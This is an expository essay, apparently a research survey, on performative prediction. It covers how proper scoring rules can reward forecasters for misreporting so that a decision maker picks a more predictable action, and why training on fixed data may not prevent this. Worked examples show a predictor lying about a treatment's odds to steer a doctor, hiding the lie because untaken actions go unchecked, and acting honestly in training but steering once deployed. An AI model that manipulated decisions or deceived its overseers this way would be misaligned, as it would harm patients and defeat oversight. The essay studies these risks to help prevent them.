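Even a conditional forecast can influence its own outcome if the action leaves some details open. A manager who reads that developer B will probably be late may hire B anyway and supervise him closely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues analyse the basic problem for a single forecast in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). In their model, the expert knows what the true probabilities would be after each possible report, but the person asking does not. A fixed point is a report that is accurate once its own influence is counted.

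Suppose an event has a 60% chance if the expert reports 60%, and each percentage point added to the report adds 0.3 points to the true probability. Then 60% is the only fixed point. But under the Brier score, the expert does best to report 67.5%, which makes the true probability 62.25%. The event is then slightly easier to predict, which improves the expected score from −0.240 to −0.238. Under the log score, the best report is about 66.6%.

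A small exaggeration raises the expected score here because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the benefit of a more predictable outcome grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. If the influence is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, and the scoring rule is also smooth, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

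They also prove limits on the inaccuracy. With two outcomes, the reported probability of an event can differ from the true one by at most 0.5 times the strength of the influence under the Brier score, and by about 0.22 times under the log score. (The paper gives 0.707 and 0.316 because it measures distance across both outcomes.) In the example the strength is 0.3, so the limits are 15 and about 7 percentage points. The actual errors are about 5 points under both scores.

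For two outcomes, if the forecast's influence is limited, some scoring rules can bring the best report as close to the truth as one likes. These rules are impractical because, as Oesterheld and colleagues show, they must penalize errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might have millions of dollars at stake near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

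The paper estimates how large the errors might be by simulating forecasts over five outcomes, using the quadratic score and randomly generating how the forecasts influence events. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the report and the truth was 0.10. The paper calls this a toy setting, and it does not show how strongly real forecasts influence events.

The scoring rule can also determine which of several accurate forecasts is best for the predictor. Suppose a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money, and the published probability matches the resulting one only at 10%, 60% and 90%. The Brier and log scores reward 10% and 90% equally, and 60% less. The special rule for two outcomes favours 90%, and its mirror image would favour 10%. Either forecast would be nearly accurate, but the choice of scoring rule would determine whether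 the bank probably survives.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, compares two forms of influence. Under "drift", the true probability moves towards the forecast, as when a forecast of inflation causes inflation. Under "reversion", an extreme forecast moves the true probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home. With drift, the expert does best to exaggerate, reporting above the true probability if it is over 50% and below it if it is under 50%. With reversion, the expert does best to misreport in the opposite direction.

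For an event that starts at 60%, Chan's formulas give a best report of 67.5% under drift of strength 0.3 and 59.0% under reversion, assuming the Brier score and no penalty for misreporting. Chan counts any departure from 60% as manipulation, but the accurate forecast under reversion is 59.6%, so part of the shift to 59.0% is honest.

Chan also calculated the best reports numerically for the quadratic, spherical and log scores, with an audit whose expected penalty rises with the size of the misreport. Under reversion, the quadratic and spherical scores kept the expert closer to the truth than the log score did. Under drift, no rule was best at every probability. Larger audit penalties reduced the misreporting without eliminating it, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. To find the best misreport, a predictor must therefore know the form of its influence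 as well as the scoring formula, because if it mistakes reversion for drift, it will exaggerate when it should understate.

### Beliefs about the rule and habits shaped by it

The predictors in these calculations use a belief about how they will be scored to work out the best report, but a trained model may have no such belief. In *FutureWorld*, the reward is minus the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, and training makes reports that earned more reward more likely in future. This can work even if the model never sees the formula. It may acquire only a habit of reporting in ways that scored well.

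Telling a predictor that the scoring rule has changed can show whether it was acting on a belief about the score or on habit. Suppose a predictor has been steering a bold decision maker from D to C, and is then told that the quadratic score now applies. It should stop if it was acting on a belief about the log score, because D now earns more, but it may carry on if it was acting on habit. A break-even credence applies only to a predictor acting on a belief, since a habit does not depend on how confident the predictor is.

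A habit can also contain very little information about the rule that produced it. When a forecaster can't affect the outcome, honest reporting gets the best expected score under every strictly proper rule. A model that learned to report honestly on such questions would behave the same whether it was trained with the log score or the Brier score, and its training would give it no reason to prefer C to D. The same model might have read about both formulas and recite them correctly if asked, but use neither when it forecasts.

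## Knowing what each action would bring about

A predictor can know its scoring rule exactly and still steer a decision badly if it is wrong about what the actions would do. Training for accuracy teaches the effects of actions more directly than it teaches anything else the predictor must know to steer, because people ask the predictor about those effects. But the training data only covers what happened after people chose an action for their own reasons. To steer, the predictor needs to know what would happen if its forecasts led someone to choose that action now.

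Statisticians write P(outcome | action) for the chance of an outcome when we observe the action, and P(outcome | do(action)) for its chance when we bring the action about. The blogger Dynomight illustrates the difference in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself reduces the risk slightly at most.

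### A treatment kept for the sickest

Suppose a hospital has two treatments for a disease. Doctors gave treatment B, a last resort, only to the sickest patients, and 5% of them recovered. They gave treatment A to everyone else, and 60% recovered. Nobody recorded how sick each patient was. An ordinary patient given B would recover 45% of the time, but no ordinary patient ever got it.

A predictor trained on this record learns to forecast 60% for A and 5% for B. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the hospital's past patients, so testing the predictor on more old cases would reveal no mistake. Now a doctor asks about an ordinary patient and will choose whichever treatment has the better forecast:

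| Reports | Treatment chosen | Log score the predictor expects | True expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 60%, B 5% | A | −0.673 | −0.673 |
| Steering: A 4%, B 5% | B | −0.199 | −1.376 |

The predictor expects steering to improve its score a lot, but its penalty doubles instead, and the patient's chance of recovery falls from 60% to 45%. If the predictor had known the true figure for B, it would have had no reason to steer, because an outcome with a 45% chance is harder to predict than one with a 60% chance. The best expected score available under B is −0.688. The predictor misjudged which treatment is more predictable because severity is a confounder, which affects both the treatment patients get and how they fare.

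Mistakes like this may be common. People tend to save drastic actions for extreme cases, where the outcome is often nearly certain whatever they do. The outcomes of those actions therefore look more predictable in the record than they would be in an ordinary case.

A predictor can have a reason to steer even if it seriously doubts the record, because it can hedge. Suppose it gives probability q to the record's figure for ordinary patients (5%) and 1 − q to the true figure (45%). If it reports 5% for B regardless, steering raises its expected score only when q is above about 0.60. But if it reports its average estimate for B, which is 0.45 − 0.4q, and a slightly lower figure for A, steering raises its expected score whenever q exceeds 0.125, because the average is then below 40% and B seems more predictable than A.

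### Why more records don't help

In a second hypothetical hospital, B cures only 5% of patients, however sick they are. If its doctors also give B only to the sickest patients, its record will look the same as the first hospital's. A predictor cannot determine from such data, however much it has, which hospital it is in.

A larger neural network would not help either. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that even a network flexible enough to represent the true causal mechanisms exactly can reproduce the observational data perfectly and still make wrong predictions about interventions. Systems whose observational data do determine the effects of interventions have measure zero among all possible systems. This result is a neural version of the "causal hierarchy theorem" of Bareinboim and colleagues.

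Extra assumptions can sometimes fill the gap. An algorithm by Xia and colleagues takes a diagram of which variables affect which, checks whether the data are enough to determine a particular effect, and estimates the effect if they are. Medical researchers face the same problem. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) warns that models trained on care records can conflate the biology of a disease with the behaviour of clinicians. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes models that estimate a patient's risk under different preventive measures, and applies them to the records of 4 million people in the UK. To use these models, researchers must already know the causal structure.

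In the hospital example, recording severity would have shown that the 5% figure came only from very sick patients, but the predictor would still have had no cases of ordinary patients on B.

An AI system that learns from text may also have read about a randomised trial of B, or enough physiology to guess that B works better in healthier people. Its knowledge of what actions do is therefore likely to be best where someone has run an experiment, and worst for one-off choices such as which developer to hire.

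### When the decision maker learns something later

With a single predictor and a decision maker who follows the max rule and has no other information, the forecasts alone determine the action. The gap then closes, because her choice of B reveals nothing new about the patient. If she learns something after reading the forecasts and acts on it, the gap reopens.

Dynomight illustrates this with two coins and a betting market on whether each will land heads. After a week, whoever runs the markets flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A is more likely to land heads, but traders will pay more for B, because if others discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay off, and if they discover that it always lands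 tails, its price will fall and the bets on it will be cancelled. When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment, revealing the nature of coin B a day before the close, traders bid B far above A.

Robin Hanson accepts the example but thinks the problem is avoidable. He points out in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when traders set prices, then information arrives, and then someone decides. He recommends letting people with inside information trade and making the decision at an announced time right after trading. Randomising the decision also works.

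The same bias can affect a predictor that is not trying to steer. Suppose the doctor examines the patient after reading the forecasts and gives B only if the patient is gravely ill. The best forecast of recovery under B is then 5%, even if the predictor knows that an ordinary patient given B would recover 45% of the time, because a strictly proper scoring rule rewards accuracy in the cases where the doctor actually chooses B. The doctor would be wrong to read the 5% as the effect of B on ordinary patients.

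### Errors and lies about actions nobody takes

When honest forecasts lead the doctor to choose A, the patient's recovery gives the forecaster no evidence about B, so its mistaken 5% estimate for B goes uncorrected. Retraining on new patients doesn't help if all the ordinary ones got A. Steering the doctor toward B would expose the error, because about nine in every twenty ordinary patients would recover on B rather than the one it expected.

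Lies go undetected for the same reason. In the original A/B example, with success rates of 50% and 25%, one predictor might sincerely believe that A succeeds 24% of the time, while another knows this is false but reports it anyway. Their reports are identical, and the outcomes cannot reveal which predictor lied. Boeken (2026) also points out, in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, that the person asking cannot tell a correct forecast for an untaken action from a wrong one.

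Shen (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied missing outcomes in neurology, where treatment decisions can make it impossible to learn how a patient would have done. Independent clinicians reviewed such patients and guessed how they would have done. Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could differ substantially in the probabilities they gave for the others. The clinicians' guesses provide some check on those probabilities, but they are only as reliable as the clinicians' knowledge.

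### When a conditional forecast has a right answer

Boeken and colleagues showed that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. If a causal diagram allows any other route, some system that fits the diagram has no correct forecast. For the forecast to describe the effect of the action, the action and outcome must also have no hidden confounder. Recorded confounders are allowed if the forecast accounts for them.

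These conditions also help a predictor that is trying to steer the decision. When they hold, B's odds are the same whether the predictor is honest or lying, so it can learn them from past cases with quite different forecasts. If the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the choice of action, a lie about A may change how B turns out. For example, a doctor who reads that A is nearly useless might give B at a higher dose. The predictor would then need to know how B's results depend on what it says about A.

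Boeken and colleagues also show how a forecaster can learn the effects of all the actions without knowing how her forecasts influence the choice. If every action has some chance of being taken whatever she reports, then fitting her model once to enough of the resulting data makes her forecasts correct, and refitting it later changes nothing. But without an estimate of how her forecasts influence the choice, she can't calculate the expected score of a given report, so she may be unable to work out a profitable lie even if she knows the effects of every action.

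The paper also offers two ways to reward honesty about the action taken. One adds a small bonus for accuracy to the utility-based reward that Oesterheld and Conitzer studied. In the A/B example, suppose success is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − squared error). An honest forecaster then earns 0.650 on average, and one that steers the decision earns 0.413. The bonus must stay below the difference in expected utility between any two actions, which is 0.25 here, so the decision maker needs to know a lower bound on that difference in advance.

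The other method removes the advantage of predictable actions by estimating how unpredictable the outcome was and correcting the score for it. The corrected score penalizes only the distance between the forecast and the true probability. This estimate requires at least two outcomes for each action the decision maker might take under the forecast. A predictor that knows all the odds can get a penalty of zero under either A or B, so it gains nothing by steering the decision.

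That guarantee doesn't cover a predictor that is unsure of the odds. Suppose it is certain that B succeeds 25% of the time, but thinks A's success rate is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. Under the quadratic version of this method, its expected penalty is 0.01 if the decision maker takes A and zero if she takes B. It would steer her towards B because it knows B's odds better.

### How precise the knowledge must be

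To choose a target, the predictor only has to rank the actions by how uncertain it is about their outcomes. The trick coin always lands the same way, but a predictor that gives heads a 59% chance expects a log score of −0.677 on it, slightly worse than the −0.673 it expects on the ordinary coin. Ignorance about an action makes it a poor target, just as real randomness does, so other things being equal, a predictor will prefer actions it knows a lot about.

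The report for the target can be quite rough. In the A/B example, B's true chance is 25%, but steering scores better than honesty if the predictor reports anything between about 8% and 50% for B and a lower number for A. The treatment example went wrong because the true chance for ordinary patients, 45%, was so far from the reported 5%.

The size of the lie depends on the probabilities. In the A/B example, the predictor has to understate A's chance by at least 25 points to make B look better, or by at least 45 points if B's chance is 5%. If the decision maker might take A anyway, the best lie also depends on A's chance, so the predictor needs a good estimate of both chances.

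### Does good performance require a causal model?

Some theorems do show that good performance implies causal knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed and still performs close to the best possible level. If it does this for a large enough range of changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The reconstruction becomes exact as the agent's performance becomes optimal. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, she must know roughly how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

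The theorem covers ordinary prediction tasks, but it assumes that the output doesn't affect the environment, so it excludes forecasts that select the action. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version without that assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. A shorter presentation of their work, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, gives an algorithm for recovering the causal model, assuming that the agent always acts optimally and that its utility function is known. The algorithm recovers how each variable depends on its causes, except for variables that the agent's decision directly affects.

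A predictor's "decision" is its forecast, which directly affects the choice of action. So this algorithm would show that a perfectly robust predictor knows what the treatments do, but not that it knows how its forecasts affect the doctor's choice of treatment.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue goals with several steps. One can extract from such an agent's behaviour the probability that each action leads to each next state. If the agent is optimal at all goals of up to 51 steps, the extracted probability for an event with a 50% chance is within 10 percentage points of the truth. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, because such an agent can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities. A forecaster answering one question at a time is not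 a multi-step agent, so the theorem doesn't show that it has a world model. But if it correctly answers questions about every action, its answers already amount to one. Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows only that the agent contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

These theorems are relevant to steering because steering changes the environment. Once the predictor steers, ordinary patients start getting B, which never happened in the record. A predictor that kept benefiting from steering in many unfamiliar settings would probably need to know a good deal about causes. Predicting old records accurately requires much less causal knowledge, and the theorems don't imply that training will teach the predictor the rest. Richens and Everitt stress that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't help when the training data fit several models equally well,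 as the hospital's record does.

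## Recognising the forecasts as its own

Suppose a hospital's doctors consult a forecasting system and give each patient whichever treatment it rates higher. A predictor could learn this from a newspaper, along with the scoring rule, the doctors' aims and the true odds for each treatment, and still not realise that it is the system the doctors consult.

Such a predictor has no reason to steer, because it does not connect its own reports to the doctor's choice. In the A/B example, the predictor can identify the gain of 0.131 only if it knows that the doctor will switch from A to B when its own report for A falls below its report for B.

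### Self-knowledge and knowledge of effects

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes building predictors that never make this connection. Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if its world model gives no special label to the system itself or to anything it causes. His example is a system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may have learned from news stories that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it does not infer that the project is "me". Byrnes argues that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective, just as Hume held that no "is" yields an "ought".

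In the discussion under the post, Byrnes says a system needs two kinds of knowledge before it can learn how its own decisions affect the world. It needs self-knowledge, meaning that its world model contains facts such as "I wrote 0 into this register". It also needs to know the effects of those actions, for example that programmers will read the register and change their behaviour. To steer the doctor, a predictor needs to represent both "I am reporting 0.24 for A" and "the doctor will read that report and choose B". The predictor that read the newspaper knows how doctors respond to the system's reports, but it cannot exploit this without self-knowledge.

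These requirements apply to deliberate steering. Byrnes contrasts bacteria, which acquire a useful mutation by chance and then keep it, with humans, who can take a useful action the first time because they foresee the result. Training by trial and error might produce steering the way evolution produces useful mutations, without the predictor knowing anything about itself.

Another commenter argued that what matters is how a system uses its self-knowledge. On this account, an agent treats its own action as a variable in its model of the world, tries different actions there, and picks one for its predicted consequences. A system that chooses its text this way is therefore an agent whether or not its memory contains the sentence "I am running on this computer", and storing that sentence would not turn a predictor into an agent.

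This suggests testing, in the A/B case, whether the predictor's forecast of the doctor's choice changes when it considers lowering its report for A. If the forecast changes, the predictor has the self-knowledge that steering requires, however it would describe itself if asked. If the forecast doesn't change, the predictor might describe its role fluently and still see nothing to gain by misreporting.

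### Being unsure whose forecasts the doctor reads

A predictor may also be unsure whether the forecasts the decision maker reads are its own. For example, twenty advisers might each send the doctor forecasts for A and B. She reads only one adviser's forecasts, and no adviser knows whose, but the hospital scores all twenty on the outcome of the treatment she gives. If the other nineteen are honest, the doctor will choose A unless she reads the dishonest adviser's forecasts, so the thresholds are the same as for a decision maker who falls back on A. The crude lie of putting A just below 0.25 raises the adviser's expected score only if he is more than 52% sure that the doctor reads his forecasts. A mild lie always raises it, but if the chance that she reads his forecasts is one in twenty, the gain is only about 0.0003.

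Now suppose the twenty advisers are copies of one AI system, and all receive the same question. A copy that considers only the effects of its own report is in the position just described. But the copies all reason alike, so if one lies, they all do, and the doctor will read a lie whichever copy she picks. A copy that takes this into account expects to gain the full 0.131 from the crude lie.

Rubi Hudson (who later wrote *Joint Scoring Rules*) and Johannes Treutlein call a predictor "acausal" if it considers what its choice reveals about the choices of similar systems. They say a causal predictor identifies itself with exactly one system in the world. Uncertainty about which copy the doctor reads therefore discourages a causal predictor from steering. It doesn't discourage an acausal predictor, because that predictor only has to recognise that the doctor's adviser reasons as it does.

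### Does recognition come by itself?

Byrnes originally expected existing methods to lead to self-unaware systems. He imagined listing a vast number of candidate world models, none with a label for "me", and shifting probability towards those that best predicted the next bit of data. After 100,000 years of video, the most probable model would contain a deep understanding of the world but no concept of itself.

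A commenter objected that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a search for good predictors might find self-aware ones. The commenter did not see how anyone could tell in advance whether it would. Two weeks later, Byrnes partly conceded the point in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), writing that cutting off a system's information about its own workings might well make it worse at modelling the world, because knowing how one came to believe something is useful.

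John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019) also argues that a forecaster would not recognise itself by default. The Predict-O-Matic is an imaginary forecasting machine from a story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. Maxwell calls current machine learning algorithms "Cartesian dualists" because they look for patterns in data about themselves as they would in any other data. The machine's world model might include something called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but he suspects the machine would need special code to treat it differently from anything else in the model.

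Maxwell illustrates this with a stock analyst who thinks Acme's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst realises that it would make investors sell, so the shares would no longer be overvalued. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that would remain true after people read it. Maxwell argues that checking how readers will react is an extra step that a forecasting machine does not take by default.

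He adds that the machine cannot use its forecast as an input while still computing it. If it tried to simulate itself to find the answer, the simulated machine would have to simulate itself too, and so on without end. But a predictor could steer without knowing in advance what it will report. It could compare several possible reports for A and predict the reaction to each, as the analyst does with possible columns.

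Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning favours simple models, and that a simple model would recognise itself. Suppose the training data contain enough information about the Predict-O-Matic that it has to model itself to predict them. It then contains the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of the Predict-O-Matic. A model that used the same machinery for both would be simpler.

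Maxwell answered that training data are rarely about the model being trained. People have to learn how brains work by observation, even though they are brains, and he suggested that the compression program zip has no special advantage in compressing its own source code. Hubinger replied that what matters is how simple the model is, not how simple the data are. In a system like the language model GPT-2, training produces nearly all of the machinery that makes the predictions, so the duplication would be inside the model. He also asked why the predictor would model itself at all if the data contained nothing about it.

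Maxwell's best reply, which did not persuade Hubinger, was that someone may assume anything that looks like a stapler works like other staplers without thinking they are all the same stapler. In the same way, a predictor could use its own machinery to work out that the hospital's system will report 0.50 for A and 0.25 for B, and that the doctor will choose A, yet still treat the doctor's choice as settled while it decides what to report. Shared machinery brings a predictor closer to recognising itself, but to steer the doctor's choice it must also see that changing its own report would change the system's.

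Maxwell's claim about training data is plausible for a predictor trained on patient records. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes to understand large language models as predictive models of the world, and the claim is much less plausible for them because internet text contains a great deal about AI systems. A commenter on Byrnes's post raised this worry about systems that read everything people write about them. Byrnes replied that a self-unaware system would take in such text as facts about the world. He argued that it could not think "Maybe they're talking about me" if its designers kept its world model strictly separate from information about how they were building it, but he admitted that he did not yet know how to program such a separation.

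Maxwell and another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, had assumed different kinds of training. Finnveden imagined a machine whose forecasts affect the outcomes used to train it. Such training would favour versions that account for their own influence, since their forecasts come true more often. Maxwell assumed training on fixed data. Finnveden agreed that a machine trained on data it could not affect, and then frozen, would probably behave as Maxwell expected.

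Finnveden also warned that developers might not notice which kind of training they were doing. If they let the machine forecast real events and update it when the outcomes arrive, they may think they are just fitting a model to known answers, although the machine can now influence the outcomes. Byrnes described a similar danger in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019). A predictor put into an interactive environment, even by accident, may include its interactions in its world model and start to give manipulative answers.

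Byrnes argued that when the training data is fixed, each step of gradient descent changes the model in a way that would have made it more likely to get a past answer right. A strategy of making future data easier to predict doesn't improve past answers, so later steps would be as likely to discard it as to keep it. He soon added a note that he was less confident of this. But in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), he still held that a learner fitted to past data has no incentive to form the idea that its computations affect anything outside the algorithm. Even if he is right, a predictor could still form that idea in some other way, such as from text about AI systems.

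### Why fixed data fit both kinds of predictor

Rubi and Johannes argue that training on fixed data doesn't determine whether a predictor becomes consequence-blind or consequence-aware. It could learn to forecast the world as it will actually develop, or as it would develop if the predictor said nothing, and in past cases these are the same. A fully consequence-blind predictor must ignore every connection between its report and the rest of the world, including what the report reveals about copies of the predictor.

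Suppose the hospital's records show that a patient received A. A consequence-blind predictor reports 0.50 because that is its estimate. A consequence-aware predictor gives whichever report would score best, which is also 0.50 because the doctor has already chosen. If the two agree on every past case, they get the same score, no matter how many records are used.

This assumes that the consequence-aware predictor can tell it is looking at a past case. If it mistakes the record for a live consultation and lies about A, training will penalise the mistake. The predictor could avoid the penalty by ignoring consequences or by getting better at telling past cases from live ones. A predictor that learned to tell them apart would be honest throughout training and could still steer doctors' decisions once they began to use it.

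Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honesty anyway. A predictor could follow the policy "report the probabilities you estimate" or the policy "report whatever maximises your expected score". Both policies require the estimates, but maximising the score takes further calculation that makes no difference in training. If training favours simpler policies, it should favour honest reporting.

They give the example of an event for which a forecast of either 80% or 30% would become accurate if announced. A score maximiser would choose 80% because its expected log score is −0.500, against −0.611 for 30%. An honest reporter would have no preference between them. In the A/B case, honest reporting rules out steering completely, even if the predictor knows the forecasts are its own.

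This argument from simplicity is compatible with Hubinger's. If both are right, training would produce a predictor that recognises its own forecasts and reports them honestly. But neither argument has experimental support, and Rubi and Johannes themselves think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default. An honest predictor need not be consequence-blind, since it can account for its own influence when it estimates the probabilities.

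### What records of past forecasts can teach

So far the records have contained only actions and outcomes. If they also contain the forecasts that people read at the time, a predictor might learn from them how forecasts affect events. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when this is possible. In one of their examples, a lender charges higher interest to borrowers with a high forecast risk of default, which makes them more likely to default.

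Suppose x measures a borrower's debts on a scale from 0 to 1, the lender's system always forecasts a risk of 0.6x, and borrowers default with probability 0.5x. The forecasts may have no effect, so that the risk is 0.5x whatever the system forecasts, or the risk may be 0.2x plus half of the forecast, which also comes to 0.5x. The lender can't tell from its records which explanation is right. But if a new system forecast 0.2x instead, the default rate would stay at 0.5x under the first explanation and fall to 0.3x under the second.

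Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a fixed rule derives each forecast from the recorded features, then without further assumptions the data do not determine the forecast's effect. They identify three situations in which the data do:

- The forecasts vary at random, so that similar people receive different forecasts.
- The forecasting rule is more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. If the direct relationship is a straight line and the forecasts follow a curve, a curve in the outcomes reveals the forecasts' influence.
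- The forecasts jump between separate values, such as "high risk" and "low risk", while everything else changes smoothly. One can then compare people just above and just below the cutoff.

The second and third also require that the direct effect of the features and the effect of the forecast simply add up.

The paper tested this on census data about incomes, with 200,000 cases and a simulated effect of forecasts. In all three favourable situations, a model given the past forecasts as an input predicted outcomes under a new forecasting system about as well as one trained on data from that system. A small amount of randomness was enough. But when the old forecasts followed a fixed linear rule, including them made the predictions worse, because the model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast. Since the effect was simulated, the experiments show that the method works when its assumptions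 hold, but not how often they hold in practice.

A predictor could have the same difficulty learning whether doctors follow forecasts. Suppose an old system rated treatment A higher for mild cases and treatment B higher for severe ones, and the doctors treated patients accordingly. They may have been following the forecasts, or they may have judged the severity of each case themselves. If the hospital later replaced the system, and similar patients began to get different treatments as the forecasts changed, the records would be evidence that the doctors follow the forecasts.

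Even then, the forecasts are a column of numbers in the data. An analyst at the hospital knows which system produced them and which will produce the next ones, but a predictor fitted to the same data may learn what the forecasts cause without learning that the next ones will be its own. Maxwell conceded that a machine trained on its own past predictions, and on how they turned out, might learn to make its predictions "more self-fulfilling".

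A commenter called Bunthut described how a mistaken belief about the forecasting system could come true even if the predictor never recognised itself. Suppose the Predict-O-Matic believes that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips, and does not realise that it is the box. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. The machine reasons that this depends on how well you protect them, which depends on what the box tells you. It expects the box to give the lowest forecast that would come true, because a low forecast would lead you to keep more records on paper and need more paperclips. That forecast would come true if given, so the machine gives it as the correct answer.

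Byrnes considered a similar case extremely unlikely, because the belief that the system is manipulative would be a "bizarrely specific modeling error". Such a belief also has less effect on conditional forecasts. A predictor with the belief that the hospital's system understates A's chance of success will predict that doctors choose B. But A still succeeds half the time when doctors use it, so the correct forecast for A remains 0.50. Bunthut suggested asking only what will happen if you take an action now, so that no new information has time to arrive between the forecast and the action.

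### The clue in the question

A predictor can tell from the question itself that someone is about to make a choice, because people rarely ask what would happen under each of several options unless they are deciding between them. Suppose one in ten of the questions a predictor receives is live, meaning that it comes from someone who will act on the forecasts, and the rest come from old records. If 80% of the live questions list several options and only 5% of the others do, then a question that lists several options has a 64% chance of being live. That is above the 52% at which even the crude lie becomes worthwhile for the predictor, assuming that any question that isn't live concerns an old case in which the patient received A.

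Ordinary training could easily create such a difference. A record contains an outcome only for the treatment the patient received, so the natural training question is "This patient was given A. Did she recover?" A doctor who has not yet decided will ask about both A and B. If trainers also asked about both treatments in every past case, and scored only the forecast for the one given, the forecaster could not use a question's form to tell whether it was live, and the chance that it was would stay at one in ten.

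A predictor can still treat this clue as evidence about some other oracle rather than itself. Rubi and Johannes imagine one that assumes, when forecasting, that it does not exist. When someone asks it an important question, it has strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer. Since it assumes it isn't there to give one, it predicts that people will build another oracle and ask that instead.

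Someone could also state the predictor's role outright by writing "We will use whichever treatment you rate higher". This states that the forecasts select the action, and "you" identifies them as the predictor's own. But a language model trained to continue text might treat "you" as a character in a transcript and predict what that character would write next. It would then report honestly if it expected the character to be honest, and might reproduce a lie if it expected the character to steer the decision.

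## When training rewards steering, with or without knowledge

Whether a predictor ends up steering depends partly on how its developers train it. Some training methods favour whatever earns a better score, including getting a more predictable action chosen. Others never compare the scores that different actions would bring. Take the original example again, where A succeeds half the time and B a quarter of the time, and suppose that a predictor puts A just below 0.25. Here is how six training arrangements treat it:

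| Training arrangement | Effect on a predictor that understates A | Favours steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training on old records | It loses 0.144 on each recorded case of A | No |
| Repeated retraining on new cases | The decision maker keeps taking B, so no new case corrects the forecast for A | No, but can preserve the error |
| Live updates that take the outcome as given | The same | No, but can preserve the error |
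| Reinforcement learning on realised scores | It gains 0.131 per decision, which reinforces its reports | Yes |
| Choosing among models by their record in use | It gets the better record | Yes |
| Updates computed through the decision | The updates hold A's forecast far below the truth | Yes |

Offline training penalises the lie of understating A, because other people chose the actions in the records. The lie can't move any of those cases to B, so it only makes the forecasts for A less accurate.

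### Updates that take the outcome as given

Developers often retrain a model on new data that its own forecasts may have influenced. Research on this problem is called *performative prediction*. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which developers fit a model, and deploying it changes the data for the next fit.

In the A/B example, the result of retraining depends on the predictor's initial forecasts. Suppose it starts with A at 0.20 and B at 0.30. The decision maker takes B, and refitting on the new cases lowers B's forecast to 0.25. That is still above 0.20, so the decision maker keeps taking B, and there are never any new cases of A to correct A's forecast. If the predictor instead starts with A at 0.30 and B at 0.40, refitting lowers B's forecast below A's, the decision maker switches to A, and both forecasts end up right.

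The first predictor gives the same forecasts and earns the same score as one that lies, but training didn't select it for its score. It was wrong about A, and training never corrected the error. The decision maker could prevent this by giving every action some chance of being chosen, which is the condition under which Boeken and colleagues showed that refitting works.

Retraining can do harm in other ways too. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) recounts earlier findings that a model can get worse if developers naively update it on outcomes its predictions influenced. If people rely on the model too heavily, retraining it on those cases makes it give more false positives.

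Developers can also update a predictor after every live case. Gradient descent calculates how the score would change if the report changed slightly, usually holding the outcome fixed even if the report influenced it. Programmers call this a stop-gradient because the calculation stops before it reaches the report's effect on the world.

Treutlein and Hudson, who also wrote *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, worked out where such training leads. The earlier example illustrates their result. An event has a 60% chance if the predictor reports 60%, and its true chance rises by 0.3 points for each point added to the report. The Brier score is best at a report of 67.5%, which makes the true chance 62.25%. A stop-gradient update treats the 62.25% as fixed and moves the report down towards it. This lowers the true chance a little, so the next update moves the report down further, until the report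 settles at 60%. Complete retraining approaches 60% in larger steps, from 67.5% to 62.25%, then 60.7%, then 60.2%.

The slope of the expected score shows why. If a report p leads to a true chance f(p), the slope under the Brier score is

2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1) f′(p)

where f′(p) is the strength of the influence, here 0.3. The first term is the benefit of a more accurate report, and it is zero when the report is exactly right. The second is the benefit of a more predictable event. At 60% the second term is 0.06, so a learner that follows the whole slope raises its report until the two terms cancel at 67.5%. A stop-gradient deletes the second term, and the updates can then come to rest only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

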